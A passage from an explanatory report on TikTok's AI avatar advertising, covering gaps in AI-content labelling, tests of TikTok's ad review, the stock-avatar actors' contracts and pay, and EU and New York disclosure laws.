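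Even so, in April 2026 China's internet regulator publicly warned three of ByteDance's AI services, including the Chinese version of CapCut, for not properly labelling AI content, as Miseviciute reported.

### Advertisements made with other tools

TikTok requires advertisers to disclose content that AI has generated or significantly edited. They can use TikTok's label or add their own caption, disclaimer, watermark or sticker. Symphony adds the disclosure to videos made with it. If a video was made elsewhere, TikTok has to find a signal in the file, detect the AI some other way or rely on the advertiser to disclose it.

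Jess Weatherbed found that AI advertisements on TikTok were not always labelled. The Verge's *Why can’t TikTok identify AI generated ads when I can?*, published in March 2026, describes Samsung phone advertisements that ran on TikTok without an AI disclosure. YouTube videos that appeared to be from the same campaign disclosed the use of AI in their descriptions. Samsung did not reply to Weatherbed. TikTok pointed to its rules but would not explain on the record why the advertisements had run without a label.

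Weatherbed could not establish whether Samsung had failed to tell TikTok that its advertisements used AI, or TikTok knew and did not tell viewers. Advertisements for Cazoo, a British used-car retailer, gained the notice "advertiser labeled as AI-generated" after Weatherbed flagged them to the companies. This suggests that TikTok could display the disclosure but had no reliable way to ensure advertisers used it.

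Nothing in the article indicates that Samsung or Cazoo used Symphony, so these cases don't show that its automatic label failed. They still affect how useful the label is, because viewers who are used to seeing it on some AI advertisements may assume that unlabelled ones are real. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which labels increased belief in misleading AI content that lacked them.

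### What tests of TikTok's review have found

A label would not have made CNN's videos acceptable, so TikTok defended itself in 2024 by pointing to its review of videos before publication. Nobody has published a test of that review using avatar videos like CNN's, but others have tested it with different material.

The closest test came four months later, when the campaign group Global Witness submitted to TikTok eight advertisements containing election falsehoods or threats. TikTok had banned all political advertising since 2019. Some of the advertisements made false claims about how to vote, such as that Americans could vote online, which is similar to CNN's script with the wrong voting day. TikTok approved four, according to *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation* (Ortutay, 2024). Facebook approved one. YouTube approved four but would not publish any without further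 identification from the testers.

TikTok replied that it had wrongly approved the four "during the first stage of moderation" but that they "did not run on our platform". They did not run because Global Witness withdrew them. TikTok's wording implies that a later stage might have caught them, but the test ended too early to show whether it would have.

Other evidence suggests that later stages also miss violations. In September 2024, NBC News found 52 politically themed advertisements running on TikTok in apparent violation of its rules, as Oremus (2024) reported in the Washington Post. But TikTok rejected the prohibited advertisements in a test that Global Witness ran before that year's British general election (*TikTok and YouTube pass new test*). How well TikTok's review works may vary by country.

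Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, listed more than 50 sexually suggestive TikTok advertisements for apps and websites that could make deepfake images of people without their consent. The advertisements had drawn tens of thousands of views in total when Copyleaks examined them between December 2025 and February 2026. In March, reporters saw more than a dozen such advertisements, and TikTok removed them after receiving a list, according to Business Insider's *TikTok ran ads for AI apps that let users undress strangers*.

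Neither the Global Witness test nor the Copyleaks list settles whether TikTok would have rejected CNN's videos:

- Global Witness used text advertisements and disguised the wording by replacing letters with numbers and symbols. CNN's avatars spoke plainly, and a reviewer or speech-recognition software might have found *Mein Kampf* read aloud easier to catch.
- Copyleaks counted advertisements that got through, not those TikTok stopped. Fifty could be a large share of the attempts or a tiny one. They also promoted a different kind of forbidden content, a year and a half after CNN's test.
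- Both concern paid advertisements. TikTok spoke of CNN attempting to "upload" its videos, which could also mean posting them from an ordinary account. Companies nearly always have stricter rules for advertisements than for users' posts, as Ortutay noted, so results for one may not carry over to the other.

Still, both add to the doubt that the Hitler audio found by Media Matters had already cast on TikTok's claim.

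### What the actors agreed to

The actors behind the stock avatars depend on TikTok's rules to prevent misuse. *He sold his likeness. Now his avatar is shilling supplements on TikTok*, an August 2025 New York Times investigation, found that several were unhappy for other reasons.

Scott Jacqmein, a 52-year-old actor in Dallas, received $750 and a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area. His avatar, which TikTok calls "Steve", has promoted an insurance marketplace, a horoscope app and a puzzle app, the last in fluent Spanish, which he doesn't speak. Another actor, who remained anonymous, was paid $500, according to documents he showed the newspaper. His avatar advertised a fibre supplement to gay men and stated sexual preferences in the ad.

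None of the performers receives royalties, though Jacqmein and others said the agency had led them to expect some. A director at a Dallas talent agency told the newspaper that actors without an agent often earn $300 to $1,000 for a commercial. The avatar fees fall within that range, but an avatar can appear in any number of advertisements. Jacqmein, who had no agent at the time, said he wished he had asked for more money or for limits on what his avatar could sell.

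Tracy Fetter, an artist and occasional comedian in the Bay Area, was content with her agreement. She received less than $1,000 and reasoned that companies would use images of her anyway, so she might as well get paid. She found it "kind of creepy" to watch her avatar discuss a tree-cutting service but said she would probably renew.

Better content checks would not address most of these complaints, because a script can embarrass an actor without breaking any rule. The horoscope and tree-cutting scripts, for example, were ordinary advertising. To prevent such embarrassment, actors would need a right of refusal like the one owners of custom avatars have. Jeanne Fromer, a law professor at New York University, told the newspaper that performers who dislike how they appear probably have little legal recourse.

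Most of the interviewed actors had expected their avatars to appear only on TikTok, but the contracts also allowed use by "third parties", which apparently included CapCut. TikTok responded that the contracts clearly stated their terms. A spokesperson added that the company keeps "strict oversight" of its advertising products and vendors and ends partnerships with agencies that don't meet its standards.

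### Why TikTok's review stops at its own platform

Some advertisers have used the avatars in ways that even those contracts don't allow. To download an avatar video, advertisers must agree to share it as an advertisement only on TikTok-branded platforms and not to remove or change any watermark. The New York Times found several advertisements that used the avatars outside TikTok without the AI label. Jacqmein saw his avatar on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, where one advertiser used it to promote a "male performance" supplement. YouTube removed that video after he complained.

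TikTok's review could not have stopped the video, because a file uploaded to YouTube never passes through TikTok. TikTok's terms still apply, so TikTok could close the advertiser's account, but it would first have to learn of the breach. In this case the actor found the video himself.

The markings offer limited help. YouTube presumably can't read TikTok's invisible watermark. If Content Credentials survive, YouTube can use them to identify the video as AI-generated and label it, but they do not oblige YouTube to enforce TikTok's terms. Labelling would also be uneven across platforms, judging by the CapCut files in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues. YouTube labelled the video, Instagram labelled both files but only in the description, and X labelled neither.

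### Which labels the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but kept that date, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm Cobalt. Article 50 imposes two relevant duties.

Companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable markings in its output. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. iMagazine's Polish report *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) confirmed that day that the duty had taken effect. The avatar tool was released before August, so this grace period would have covered it until this week.

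Businesses that use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, a deepfake need only resemble a person who exists or plausibly could, and falsely appear authentic or truthful. A lifelike avatar giving what looks like a personal testimonial would probably qualify, even though the actor consented. An advertiser who cuts off TikTok's label and adds no disclosure of its own may therefore be breaking the law as well as TikTok's terms. Deepfakes made before 2 August don't need to be labelled retroactively, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

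Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) reported that New York's law has applied since 9 June 2026. The law requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose a "synthetic performer" if they know one appears in their advertisement. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

The law may not cover Symphony's stock avatars. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as one "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer", but people who know Jacqmein regularly recognise him in his avatar's advertisements. A person invented by Seedance fits the definition better than "Steve" does. Loeb & Loeb's *Will there be a New York law requiring disclosure of AI use* (2025) noted that even where the law applies, the advertiser is liable, not the platform that distributes the advertisement.
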